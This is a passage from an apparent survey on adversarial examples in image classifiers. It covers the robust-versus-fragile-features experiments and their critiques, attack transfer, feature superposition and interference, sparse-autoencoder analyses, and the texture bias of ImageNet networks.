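| Ordinary, rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

The classifiers in the last two rows were trained in the same way and differ only in the pictures they were trained on. This is evidence against any theory that ordinary training produces fragile classifiers whatever the data. The pictures also do not seem to merely encode the first network's parameters, because networks with other architectures gave the same results.

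The robustness is real, since attacks with up to 2,500 steps hardly reduced it, but only some of it carries over to ordinary images. A network of this kind withstood attacks with an L2 budget of 0.25 on 77 per cent of the rebuilt training pictures, 62 per cent of test pictures rebuilt in the same way, and 48 per cent of ordinary test pictures.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, later repeated the experiment using AutoAttack. With an L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy under attack was 18.93 per cent, close to the original result. With an L-infinity budget of 4/255, it ranged from 12.37 per cent down to 2.21 per cent, depending on the set-up. That budget allows an L2 size of up to 0.87, so the attack was stronger as well as different, but 2 per cent is barely better than an undefended network. Li and colleagues conclude that cleaning the data alone cannot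 make a classifier robust. The experiment shows that the data matter but does not rule out other causes.

### Small perturbations and wrong labels

The second experiment does the reverse, and keeps only the fragile features. It has five steps.

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, choose a target class.
3. Run a targeted attack that makes the network give the image that class, with an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, this moves each pixel value by little more than two steps out of 255.
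4. Save the altered image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

In one version of the training set, a program picks each image's target label at random. In the other, the target for each class is always the next class on the list, so all the cats are labelled "deer", all the dogs are labelled "frog", and every label looks wrong to a person.

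Ilyas and colleagues did the same with a restricted version of ImageNet, which groups 203 of the original classes into nine, including dogs, birds and insects. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed label shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |

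Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The chance level on the restricted set is less clear, because 118 of its 203 original classes are dogs. If the test photographs keep that proportion, answering "dog" every time would score 58 per cent, but a network wouldn't learn to do that from either relabelled training set, because "dog" is not the most common label in either.

The fixed shift is the harder test. A network could fit this training set with either of two rules. It could label images by what people see, so that anything with a cat's face and fur is a "deer", or by the perturbation, so that anything with the faint deer pattern is a "deer". On an ordinary photograph of a cat, the first rule gives "deer" and the second gives "cat", provided that such photographs contain the faint cat pattern. The network gave the correct label 43.7 per cent of the time and the shifted label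 16.2 per cent.

When Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on a robust network instead, the result reversed, and the new network gave the correct label 5.8 per cent of the time and the shifted label 65.5 per cent of the time. A robust network ignores most fragile patterns, so attacking it adds few of them to the pictures, and the new network had only the visible patterns to learn from.

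The conclusion that Ilyas and colleagues draw depends on four claims:

- only fragile patterns connect the altered pictures to their new labels;
- the new network learned those patterns from the perturbations;
- the same patterns occur in ordinary photographs, because the network did well on them;
- ordinary networks use these patterns, which is why attacks work and why they transfer.

Three months after the paper came out, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on it, with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) introduce them in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Several of the comments question specific claims in the paper.

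### Visible patterns that leak in

Even with random labels, something visible can connect a picture to its label. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), which gives the original team's replies, uses the example of a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a budget that can shift it by 0.1. The feature rises to 1.1 for a cat labelled "cat" and falls to 0.9 for a cat labelled "dog". For dogs, the values are −0.9 and −1.1. The feature therefore averages 0.1 among pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 among those labelled "dog". The shift is slight, but it is toward the assigned label in every picture, so a network can learn from it.

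Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a classifier could learn in this way. He trained a linear classifier on only ten linear features, all provably robust, and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. With random labels it scored 23.5 per cent. Goh compares this with 88 per cent, but that figure is for restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3 per cent. He calls his result a weak lower bound, since a deep network could find robust features that a linear one cannot. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar result in their own control, where random labels with perturbations from a robust network still gave 25.2 per cent.

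With the fixed shift, the same test gave 6.81 per cent, which is worse than guessing. In the example above, every cat now has the label "dog" and a value of 0.9, so the feature is strongly associated with the wrong label, and the perturbation cannot reverse that association. Goh concluded that fragile features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in this version. The original team replied that they had designed the fixed shift for this reason. The 43.7 per cent result is therefore better evidence than the 63.3 per cent result.

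The fixed shift also addresses Goh's mixed feature. An attack on that feature would change only its useless part, so the new network would learn to connect the outline to the wrong class and would then fail on ordinary photographs.

### Learning without perturbations

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1 per cent accuracy on the test images. He then had it label the 50,000 training images and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong, leaving the images unaltered and giving them the network's wrong labels. A new network trained only on these images scored 49.7 per cent on the ordinary test set.

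In his second demonstration, he trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits, then used it to label pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothes. It might label a dress as an "8", for example. A new network trained on the clothing pictures with these labels classified 91.04 per cent of real digits correctly, and 94.5 per cent after he adjusted the brightness of the clothing pictures to match the digits.

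Wallace explains the relabelling experiment as a special case of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another from its outputs. A trained network produced the wrong labels, so they carry information about that network, which the new network partly recovers.

The original team agreed that one network passes something on to the other, and replied that it passes on features. A half-trained network might label a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green with frogs. A new network trained on that mistake can learn the same association and use it to recognise real frogs. If the features passed on did not predict anything, the new network would do badly on ordinary photographs.

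The reply answers the objection to the claim that the new network learned something useful, but it is less convincing as an answer to doubts about what the perturbations look like. Pictures of dresses taught a network to read digits although they contain no digits. A perturbation might likewise teach a network about deer without containing anything found in photographs of deer, if it triggers the same response in the first network in a different way. The next section discusses this possibility through an account based on overlapping features inside a network.

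### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, asked whether every adversarial example contains features of its target class. Suppose an attack turns a dog into an "airplane". Airplanes usually appear against the sky, so the gradient may well make the picture slightly bluer, and that is real evidence for the class. Nakkiran tried to leave such evidence out. He trained ten more networks of the same design, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different random starting parameters, and looked for the perturbation that minimises

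$$L(f,\,x+\delta,\,t)\;+\;\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The first term pulls the attacked network *f* towards the target class *t*. The second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class *y*. Image changes that would move all the networks towards *t* raise the second term, so the search avoids them.

These perturbations misled the attacked network about 99 per cent of the time, as often as ordinary ones, but they rarely misled a newly trained network that was not among the ten. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, 0.8 per cent of them transferred to the new network, compared with 52.1 per cent of ordinary ones. With an L2 limit of 2.5, the figures were 1.7 and 82.5 per cent.

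Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-shift experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The table shows what the new networks answered on ordinary test images.

| Perturbations used for training | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, L2 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, L2 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary attack, L-infinity 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
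| Nakkiran, his own attack, L2 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, his own attack, L-infinity 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Because his own perturbations contained no usable pattern, the new networks learned nothing about the target classes from them. The networks instead learned what the pictures visibly showed, with the labels shifted by one.

The result also weakens the simplest form of Wallace's account. In both of Nakkiran's training sets, every picture carries the label that the attacked network gives it. If a new network could recover the old one from any such set, it should have learned equally well from both.

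The middle rows deserve more attention than they usually get. The original team present their result as a sign that networks can prefer fragile features to visible ones. In Nakkiran's L-infinity version, an ordinary attack produced a network that favoured the visible patterns by 40.4 to 23.7 per cent. His budgets and network differ from theirs, so the preference seems to depend on the set-up. The finding that the perturbations teach something about the target class is better supported, since 23.7 per cent is still well above chance.

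Nakkiran also constructed a problem in which fragile features should not exist. Every picture is all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and a good classifier would withstand changes of up to 0.9 at every pixel. He trained a network on 10,000 such pictures until it matched 99.9 per cent of their labels, which meant memorising the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then made it misclassify almost every test picture. After a single pass through the data, before it had memorised anything, the network was robust. These adversarial examples come from overfitting, because the data contain no faint pattern to learn.

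Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that adversarial examples come only from features. They had argued that fixing a model's faults will not remove all adversarial examples, because some depend on patterns that really do predict the class. Nakkiran holds that some adversarial examples exploit features and others exploit faults, and that standard attacks mostly find features. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), introduced in the first section, also argues that both kinds exist. Nakkiran's attack is designed to exclude whatever networks have in common, so it shows that a small change to nearly any picture can exploit a weakness specific to one network, but not how much ordinary attacks rely on such weaknesses.

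He also pointed out a practical consequence. If someone perturbs photographs of birds faintly towards "cat" and keeps the correct label "bird", a network trained on them learns that the faint cat pattern means "bird", and will tend to call real cats birds. Going by the 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, someone who could alter every training picture imperceptibly, without changing any labels, could make a network give shifted answers almost half the time.

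### Why attacks transfer

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that two networks trained on different images of digits make some of the same mistakes, which neither pockets of error nor tilted boundaries explained well. Ilyas and colleagues explain that if fragile features belong to the data, networks trained on different samples of the same kind of picture will learn many of the same features. A perturbation that fools one network by manipulating such a feature will then fool the others too.

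This implies that networks using the same features should share weaknesses. Ilyas and colleagues used a network called ResNet-50 to make the perturbations in the fixed-shift training set, then trained five other architectures on that set. An architecture that learns well from it presumably picks up the features ResNet-50 uses. The researchers then trained the same five architectures on normal data and measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples misled them. The better an architecture had learned from the fixed-shift set, the more often the attacks transferred to it, and this held for targeted attacks too.

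Five architectures and one source network are a small sample. Nakkiran's perturbations add a useful point at the other extreme, since they neither mislead other networks nor help a new one learn to classify real photographs, and Engstrom and colleagues report that they fit the trend line. The two properties did not have to go together, because perturbations that mislead other networks could have been useless for training a new one.

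Ford and colleagues traced errors under attack to errors under noise but did not explain the errors under noise. Shared features would also explain those, because random noise should disturb faint patterns more than visible ones. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues are consistent with this account if each is a fragile feature strong enough to work on any photograph. The finding is harder to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that adversarial examples are a by-product of overfitting, because a quirk of the training sample should not help a new network classify test photographs.

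### Whiskers or watermarks

These results don't show what the fragile patterns are. They could be unrelated to the animal, like a faint watermark that happens to appear on pictures of cats, or they could be small parts of what people see, such as the whiskers or the texture of a nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argued in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many are small parts of what people see, and described them as entangled with the visible patterns.

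Their test combines the two experiments. They trained networks on relabelled pictures, so that the networks should have learned only fragile features, and then tested them on pictures rebuilt from a robust network, in which only visible features should predict the class. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, these networks would do no better than chance. A network trained on labels changed by a fixed shift should do worse than chance, because the visible patterns in its training pictures appeared only with the wrong labels. The table gives results for test pictures rebuilt from a network with a training budget of 0.5.

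| Training labels | Dataset | Ordinary test images | Rebuilt test images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 23.4% | 10% |
| Fixed shift | CIFAR-10 | 21.9% | 14.3% | 10% |
| Random | Nine ImageNet groups | 49.2% | 28.6% | 11.1% |
| Fixed shift | Nine ImageNet groups | 38.3% | 24.4% | 11.1% |

All four networks beat chance on the rebuilt pictures, which Springer and colleagues take as proof of entanglement. It is good evidence, but the inference holds only if the rebuilt pictures contain no separate fragile patterns, and no available robust network is robust enough to guarantee that. The robust network that Ilyas and colleagues used still lost 20 percentage points of accuracy under attack, so it must respond to some fragile patterns, and rebuilding a picture would copy those too. On CIFAR-10, the fixed-shift result is only four points above chance, which a modest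 amount of copying might explain.

Springer and colleagues' results on ordinary test images also serve as a replication of the relabelling experiment. Their networks scored 46.8 and 21.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.3 and 43.7 per cent in the original experiment. The effect appeared again, but its size is still very uncertain.

If the entanglement hypothesis is right, a perturbation may look like noise only because it contains features such as whiskers without the rest of the cat. Attacks computed on robust networks should also transfer better to other networks, because their perturbations have to change patterns that many networks respond to. Springer and colleagues report that they did, for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

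### Useful to whom?

All the networks so far learned from labelled pictures. Li and colleagues asked whether the fragile features help a network that learns without labels. They tried three methods: contrastive learning, in which the network learns to recognise two altered versions of one picture as the same; masked image modelling, in which it fills in missing patches; and a diffusion model, which learns to remove added noise. They then left the network unchanged and used labels to train a linear classifier on its outputs, to see how much the network had learned about the classes.

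They made their pictures with the first experiment's method. The robust set preserved what a robust network responds to, and the fragile set preserved what an ordinary network responds to. Each score is the accuracy divided by what the same training method achieved on the original images, so a score of 1 means no accuracy was lost. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across all the training methods was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the fragile set. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the fragile set scored 0.645 with ordinary labelled training. With a diffusion model, it scored only 0.141, while the robust set scored 0.861.

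Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are not really useful and are closer to shortcuts that work for one way of learning, but that may be too strong. A picture in the fragile set looks like its random starting image, perhaps a truck, with a faint pattern of another class on top. Training without labels favours learning about the truck over the faint pattern. The linear classifier then has to find the label in outputs that mostly describe the truck. The low scores show that these methods do not pick up the patterns, which could be true even if the patterns predict the class well. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and by that definition the features are still useful.

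The result limits their account of transfer. Li and colleagues also attacked networks trained in each of the four ways and tried the altered pictures on the others. Attacks transferred well between three different architectures that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks with the same architecture that had learned in different ways. The way a network learns therefore seems to determine which features it picks up. If the features simply belonged to the data, we might expect any network that learned from those data to pick them up.

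The debate has mostly treated the fragile patterns as either real signals in the photographs or accidents of a model, but they could also be artefacts. Artefacts are regular, repeatable patterns that arise from the way an instrument handles what it measures. For example, the pitch of a train's horn drops predictably as the train passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. Listeners will misunderstand the drop unless they know about the Doppler effect, which lets them work out the train's speed from it.

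Signal processing offers a closer parallel. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. If the signal jumps from low to high, the sum overshoots just beside the jump, and adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump without ever removing it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but misrepresents the signal's height. A network also builds its answer out of many simple functions, and it may similarly produce a response that reliably occurs with images of deer but corresponds to nothing on the animal.

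An artefact of this kind would pass the tests in this section because it would correlate with the label, a second network could learn it, and networks that process pictures in similar ways would share it. It would also tend to disappear when the training method changed, as Li and colleagues found, although entangled or very faint signals might disappear too.

An artefact can still be worth studying. Early GANs left a faint checkerboard in their pictures, and once researchers had traced it to particular design choices interacting with the data, they could predict where it would appear and reduce it. A pattern can also be worth studying if it means nothing to people. Human eyes evolved to notice what mattered to our ancestors, and a network may respond to regularities in a photograph or a protein that nobody can see or put into words. Ilyas and colleagues similarly call adversarial examples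 a human phenomenon, because people chose the measure of similarity that treats the original and altered pictures as the same.

Whether a fragile pattern is safe to rely on depends on where it comes from. Whiskers will keep predicting cats in new photographs, but an artefact may stop doing so when the camera or the network changes. Experiments that rebuild or relabel a training set can show that a pattern predicts the class, but finding its origin requires examining how the network computes its response.

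## Feature overlap inside the network

A faint pattern can raise a network's "deer" score without resembling any part of a deer. One possible reason is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features then overlap, so activating one partly activates others, which is called interference.

### Five features in two dimensions

Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think a network represents a feature, such as a floppy ear, as a direction in this space. The farther the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the directions can be slightly off from right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially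 with the number of dimensions.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to find out when this happens. Each network compresses a list of feature values *x* into a smaller number of hidden units *h*, then tries to recover the list:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. How the network stored five features in two hidden units depended on how often they were absent. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

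If all the directions have length 1, the overlap between two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbouring corners of the pentagon overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. To read off feature *j*, the network measures how far the point lies along its direction $v_j$. With $a_i$ for the strength of feature *i*, the reading is

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

Interference is the sum of what other active features add to a target feature's reading through overlap. Suppose the target is absent from a picture and overlaps by 0.1 with each of 20 other features. An ordinary picture might contain one of the 20 at full strength, which adds 0.1 to the target's reading. A constant *b* of −0.15 makes the result negative, and ReLU turns it into zero. An attacker instead activates all 20 features by 0.2 each, a combination that ordinary pictures almost never contain. This adds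 20 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.4, and 0.25 remains after subtracting 0.15. The network now responds as if the target feature were present, although the attacker hasn't activated it directly.

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument also applies to features in place of pixels, and the size of the effect again depends on the norm. If the attacker may change every feature, including the target, by up to 0.2, overlap triples the largest possible shift in the reading, from 0.2 to 0.6. If the limit is instead on the L2 size of the change, the same overlaps increase the largest shift by only about 10 per cent. Interference is a serious weakness under an L2 limit only if the overlaps are larger or far more numerous.

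### From overlap to vulnerability

Elhage and colleagues were the first to connect superposition with adversarial examples. They attacked their toy networks with perturbations whose L2 size was at most a tenth of that of an average input. Gradient attacks worked badly, because the ReLU units were at zero about 99 per cent of the time and masked the gradient, so the team calculated the best attack on each feature directly. As superposition formed, vulnerability rose more than threefold, closely following the number of features per dimension:

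$$\text{features per dimension}=\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squares of the entries in *W*. Each fully represented feature adds about 1 and each dropped feature adds 0, so the sum is roughly the number of features the network has stored. The divisor *m* is the number of hidden units, not the number of features, so a network that stores 100 features in 20 hidden units scores 5.

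More training data would not necessarily help, since overlap can be the best solution even with unlimited data. If this account is right, robust networks should be less accurate, because they have to give up features, and easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. They found that adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training on attacks with 80 per cent of the input's L2 norm.

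Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, a much stronger claim. Their toy networks had 100 features and 20 hidden units. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how rarely the features occurred, and its correlation with vulnerability to the kind of attack Elhage and colleagues used was about 0.99. They also tested whether making the networks more robust would affect superposition, and found that adversarial training reduced it.

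The correlation is strong, but making features rarer changes the data as well as the overlap. Gorton and Lewis found that networks with the same amount of superposition could differ in robustness if their features were arranged differently. The number of features per dimension therefore can't fully explain robustness, even in a toy network.

### Why the arrangement matters

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, first appeared in October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues worked out the effects of this overlap in an artificial task. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence, so the correct answer is known even after an attack. A linear network compresses the evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes and then scores each class.

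For a given L2 budget, the perturbation that most increases class *k*'s lead over class *j* is proportional to

$$W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

where $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. Take three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 at (1, 0) and class 2 at (0, 1). The attacker wants to change the answer from class 1 to class 2. The table shows the relative change to each class's evidence for two possible positions of class 3.

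| Evidence for | Class 3 at (0.71, 0.71) | Class 3 at (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Class 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Class 3 | 0 | −1.41 |

With class 3 in the second position, the largest change is to a class that is neither the original nor the target. That change would look arbitrary to someone who sees only the input. Both networks have the same number of classes and dimensions, so the difference comes entirely from how the classes are arranged.

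The perturbations that PGD found closely matched this formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This match is weaker support than it seems, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and a gradient attack is almost certain to find it.

The experiments that remove the overlap are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts found no perturbation that changed its prediction but not the correct label. The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent for other combinations.

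| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Within each row, the number of classes rises with the overlap, and more classes mean more ways to be wrong. Comparing results diagonally avoids most of this problem. Eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1 per cent, while ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2 per cent. The larger network was far more robust despite its harder task, presumably because its classes had more room.

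### The same overlaps in different networks

The arrangement could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, all the overlaps are identical, and so is the best perturbation for each pair of classes. Separately trained networks only have to learn similar arrangements for an attack to transfer between them.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tended to be active together. For each kind of data, they compared 45 pairs of networks that started from different random parameters.

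| Training data | Similarity of arrangements (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Inputs linked in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Inputs linked in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

When inputs are independent, many arrangements of features work equally well, and each network learns a different one. When inputs are correlated, fewer arrangements work well, so the networks end up alike. This could explain why Szegedy and colleagues' networks, trained on different halves of MNIST, made some of the same mistakes, because both halves contain the same strokes in the same combinations.

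Image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 also developed similar overlaps between classes, such as cats being closer to dogs. But when the team started from a network already trained on millions of photographs, the ten classes ended up almost evenly spaced and in a different order each time. That network was nearly 100 per cent accurate. If shared overlaps between classes were the main reason attacks transfer, attacks should transfer less well between networks like these. The team did not test this prediction.

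### Narrowing the last layer of an image classifier

Stevinson and colleagues studied overlap in image classifiers by inserting a narrow layer just before the final scores of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. When this layer has only two dimensions, the directions for CIFAR-10's ten classes must overlap heavily, while ten dimensions leave room for all of them. They tested whether the overlaps predicted which other classes an attack would affect. For example, a perturbation that changed the network's label from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

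The table gives averages over five networks. The attack is PGD with an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

| Dimensions before the final scores | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
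| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation in the first row is high partly because the network computes ten scores from only two numbers. Any change to one score therefore changes most of the others, regardless of what makes the network vulnerable.

The last column matters most for the causal claim. Average overlap fell to a fifth of its original value, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the networks are not fragile merely because a narrow layer reduces their capacity. That is reasonable, since accuracy under blur, noise and simulated weather rose from 50.2 to 77.2 per cent over the same range. But the figures also suggest that overlap in the last layer did not make these networks vulnerable. Earlier layers may contain many overlapping features, which widening the last layer would not separate.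 Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary, and their clearest evidence that it is sufficient comes from the artificial task.

Overlap can also arise without a narrow layer. The team increased weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, and the number of the network's 384 dimensions that accounted for 95 per cent of the variation fell from 29 to 6. The correlation with the predicted side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The team warns that ordinary regularisation may therefore create vulnerability. Tanay and Griffin predicted the opposite effect and found it in linear classifiers. The new figures do not settle the disagreement because they measure the pattern of side effects, not accuracy under attack.

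### Looking for hidden features with a sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows in advance what the features in the earlier layers are. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations (output values) of a layer in another network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as mapping tangled activations into a much larger space where only a few values are active at a time.

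Gorton and Lewis applied the method to ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier whose last layer before the scores has 512 dimensions. Their autoencoders have eight times as many candidate features as the layer has dimensions, so 4,096 in this case. In one common design, the autoencoder keeps only the *k* strongest candidates for each image, sets the rest to zero, and tries to rebuild the original activations as a weighted sum of the directions it has kept:

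$$h\approx\sum_{i=1}^{4096} f_i\,d_i,\qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } f_i \text{ above zero}$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of candidate *i* and $f_i$ is its strength. Training adjusts the autoencoder to reduce the squared error of the rebuilt activations.

Gorton and Lewis compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with versions adversarially trained at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. They used autoencoders limited to 8, 16 or 32 active features to reconstruct each network's activations. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the adversarially trained networks' activations more accurately than the ordinary network's. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less interference, and so less superposition.

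Other differences could produce the same result. Imagine two networks that each give every feature its own dimension, so neither has any superposition. The first activates about 50 features per image and the second about 20. An autoencoder limited to 32 active features per image can rebuild the second network's activations but not the first's. A robust network may therefore have a lower error because it activates fewer features per image, rather than because its features overlap less.

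Gorton and Lewis also counted active features in attacked pictures. In the last group of layers, a repeated-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features slightly. A one-step attack raised it only to 128. One-step attacks often mislead undefended networks too, so a large increase does not seem necessary for an attack to succeed.

In a preliminary experiment, Stevinson and colleagues took pictures on which an attack had reduced accuracy to zero. They replaced the activations of a CLIP image encoder, one layer at a time, with reconstructions from an autoencoder trained on ordinary pictures. At most 11 per cent of the answers became correct again, so the reconstructions preserved most of whatever had misled the network.

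*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports a conflicting result using a different measure. It uses the entropy of an autoencoder's activations to estimate how many units a network would need to store its features without interference. Four equally active features count as four, but if one accounts for nearly all the activity, the four together count as little more than one. The paper reports that adversarial training can increase the estimated number of units while making the network more robust. Both findings rely on indirect estimates, which may disagree because they respond to different things.

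The causal claim therefore remains unproven for real image classifiers. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not manipulate superposition directly in ResNet-18 to see whether robustness changed. Instead, they changed robustness and then estimated superposition, which cannot show that overlapping features made the original network vulnerable. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), superposition can make single units in toy models respond to several unrelated things, but nobody has measured how much it contributes to such units in trained networks compared with other causes. The survey also cites counterexamples, in some models, to the assumption that every concept corresponds to a direction.

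### Fewer features left to overlap

Adversarial training might reduce superposition because it makes a network drop its non-robust features, which Ilyas and colleagues describe as useful but fragile. Elimadi argues for this explanation in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), using toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. He counted a feature as dropped if its direction had shrunk almost to zero. The adversarially trained networks dropped more features than the ordinary ones at all four levels of rarity in his main comparison, but he had chosen those levels because the difference appeared consistently there.

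In a second experiment he decided in advance which features would be fragile. Thirty features had values of up to 6, and the other 70 had values of at most 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at every level of rarity, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

The match is perfect but not very surprising. Elimadi set the attack's L2 budget at a tenth of the average size of an input, or roughly 1. That is several times what an attacker needs to erase a feature of 0.2. Training also did little to preserve such features, because the network was trained to reproduce its input, and ignoring a feature of 0.2 adds only 0.04 to the squared error, compared with 36 for a feature of 6. Ilyas and colleagues' fragile features, by contrast, are very useful for classifying ordinary photographs, so a classifier that drops them loses accuracy. Elimadi acknowledges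 that his version is only an approximation and that the explanation still needs testing on real networks.

If he is right, the reduction in superposition may be a side effect. A network could become robust because it no longer relies on fragile patterns, which would leave more room for its remaining features. Gorton and Lewis would then have seen the same results for ResNet-18 even if overlap had contributed nothing to the original vulnerability.

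### Fragile patterns or crowded storage

Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to the data, so any network that uses a fragile pattern is vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues argue that fragility depends on how the network stores the pattern. On their account, the same feature could be robust in a network that keeps it separate from the directions that decide the class, and fragile in one where it overlaps with them.

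Giving every feature in a classifier its own dimension, without changing which features it uses, would help show whether overlap or fragile patterns cause adversarial examples, but nobody has managed this in a real network. If overlap were the only cause, an attack would then have to change the features that count as evidence for a class by enough to alter the decision. If fragile patterns were the cause, a small perturbation would still be enough, because those patterns are easy to reverse wherever the network stores them.

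A simple version of the overlap account does not easily explain the relabelling experiment in the previous section. If a perturbation raised the "deer" score only by slightly activating 20 unrelated features, a new network trained on images perturbed this way and labelled "deer" should learn to connect those features with deer, which would not help it recognise a real one. But the networks in the experiment recognised ordinary photographs far better than chance.

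Shared arrangements may explain this result. The new network trains on photographs in which the same things appear together, so its features may overlap in much the same way as the first network's. The 20 small activations would then add up along its own deer direction too, and training would connect that direction with the label "deer". A real deer would activate the same direction without any interference, so the network could label it correctly even though the perturbation contained no part of a deer. Stevinson and colleagues' transfer results make this plausible, but the team did not repeat the relabelling experiment.

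Nakkiran constructed perturbations that misled one network but did not transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. On the overlap view, these perturbations would exploit overlaps specific to the original network. Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between networks that learned in different ways. This fits the overlap view too, since such networks probably store different features and so have different overlaps. But both results are compatible with the fragile-features account, which allows for faults specific to one model and for networks that pick up different patterns.

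Both causes could also operate in the same attack. Photographs may contain many faint patterns that each help a little with classification, and a network that learns them all has to represent them in overlapping ways. An attacker could then reverse some of the patterns directly and shift the network's output further through their overlap with others.

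## Texture, fine detail and written words

An attack searches for the worst change to a particular picture, so it can expose a sensitivity that rarely matters on ordinary pictures. To study what a classifier uses, researchers can instead change one aspect of many pictures in the same way and count how the labels change, as with the mallard on snow in the first section. If perturbations reveal how networks normally classify, these simpler tests should lead to the same conclusions.

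### A cat with the skin of an elephant

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made pictures that combine the shape of one class with the surface of another. In the best-known one, elephant skin fills the outline of a tabby cat. People call it a cat, but ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, ranked "Indian elephant" first with a probability of 63.9 per cent, followed by indri and black swan.

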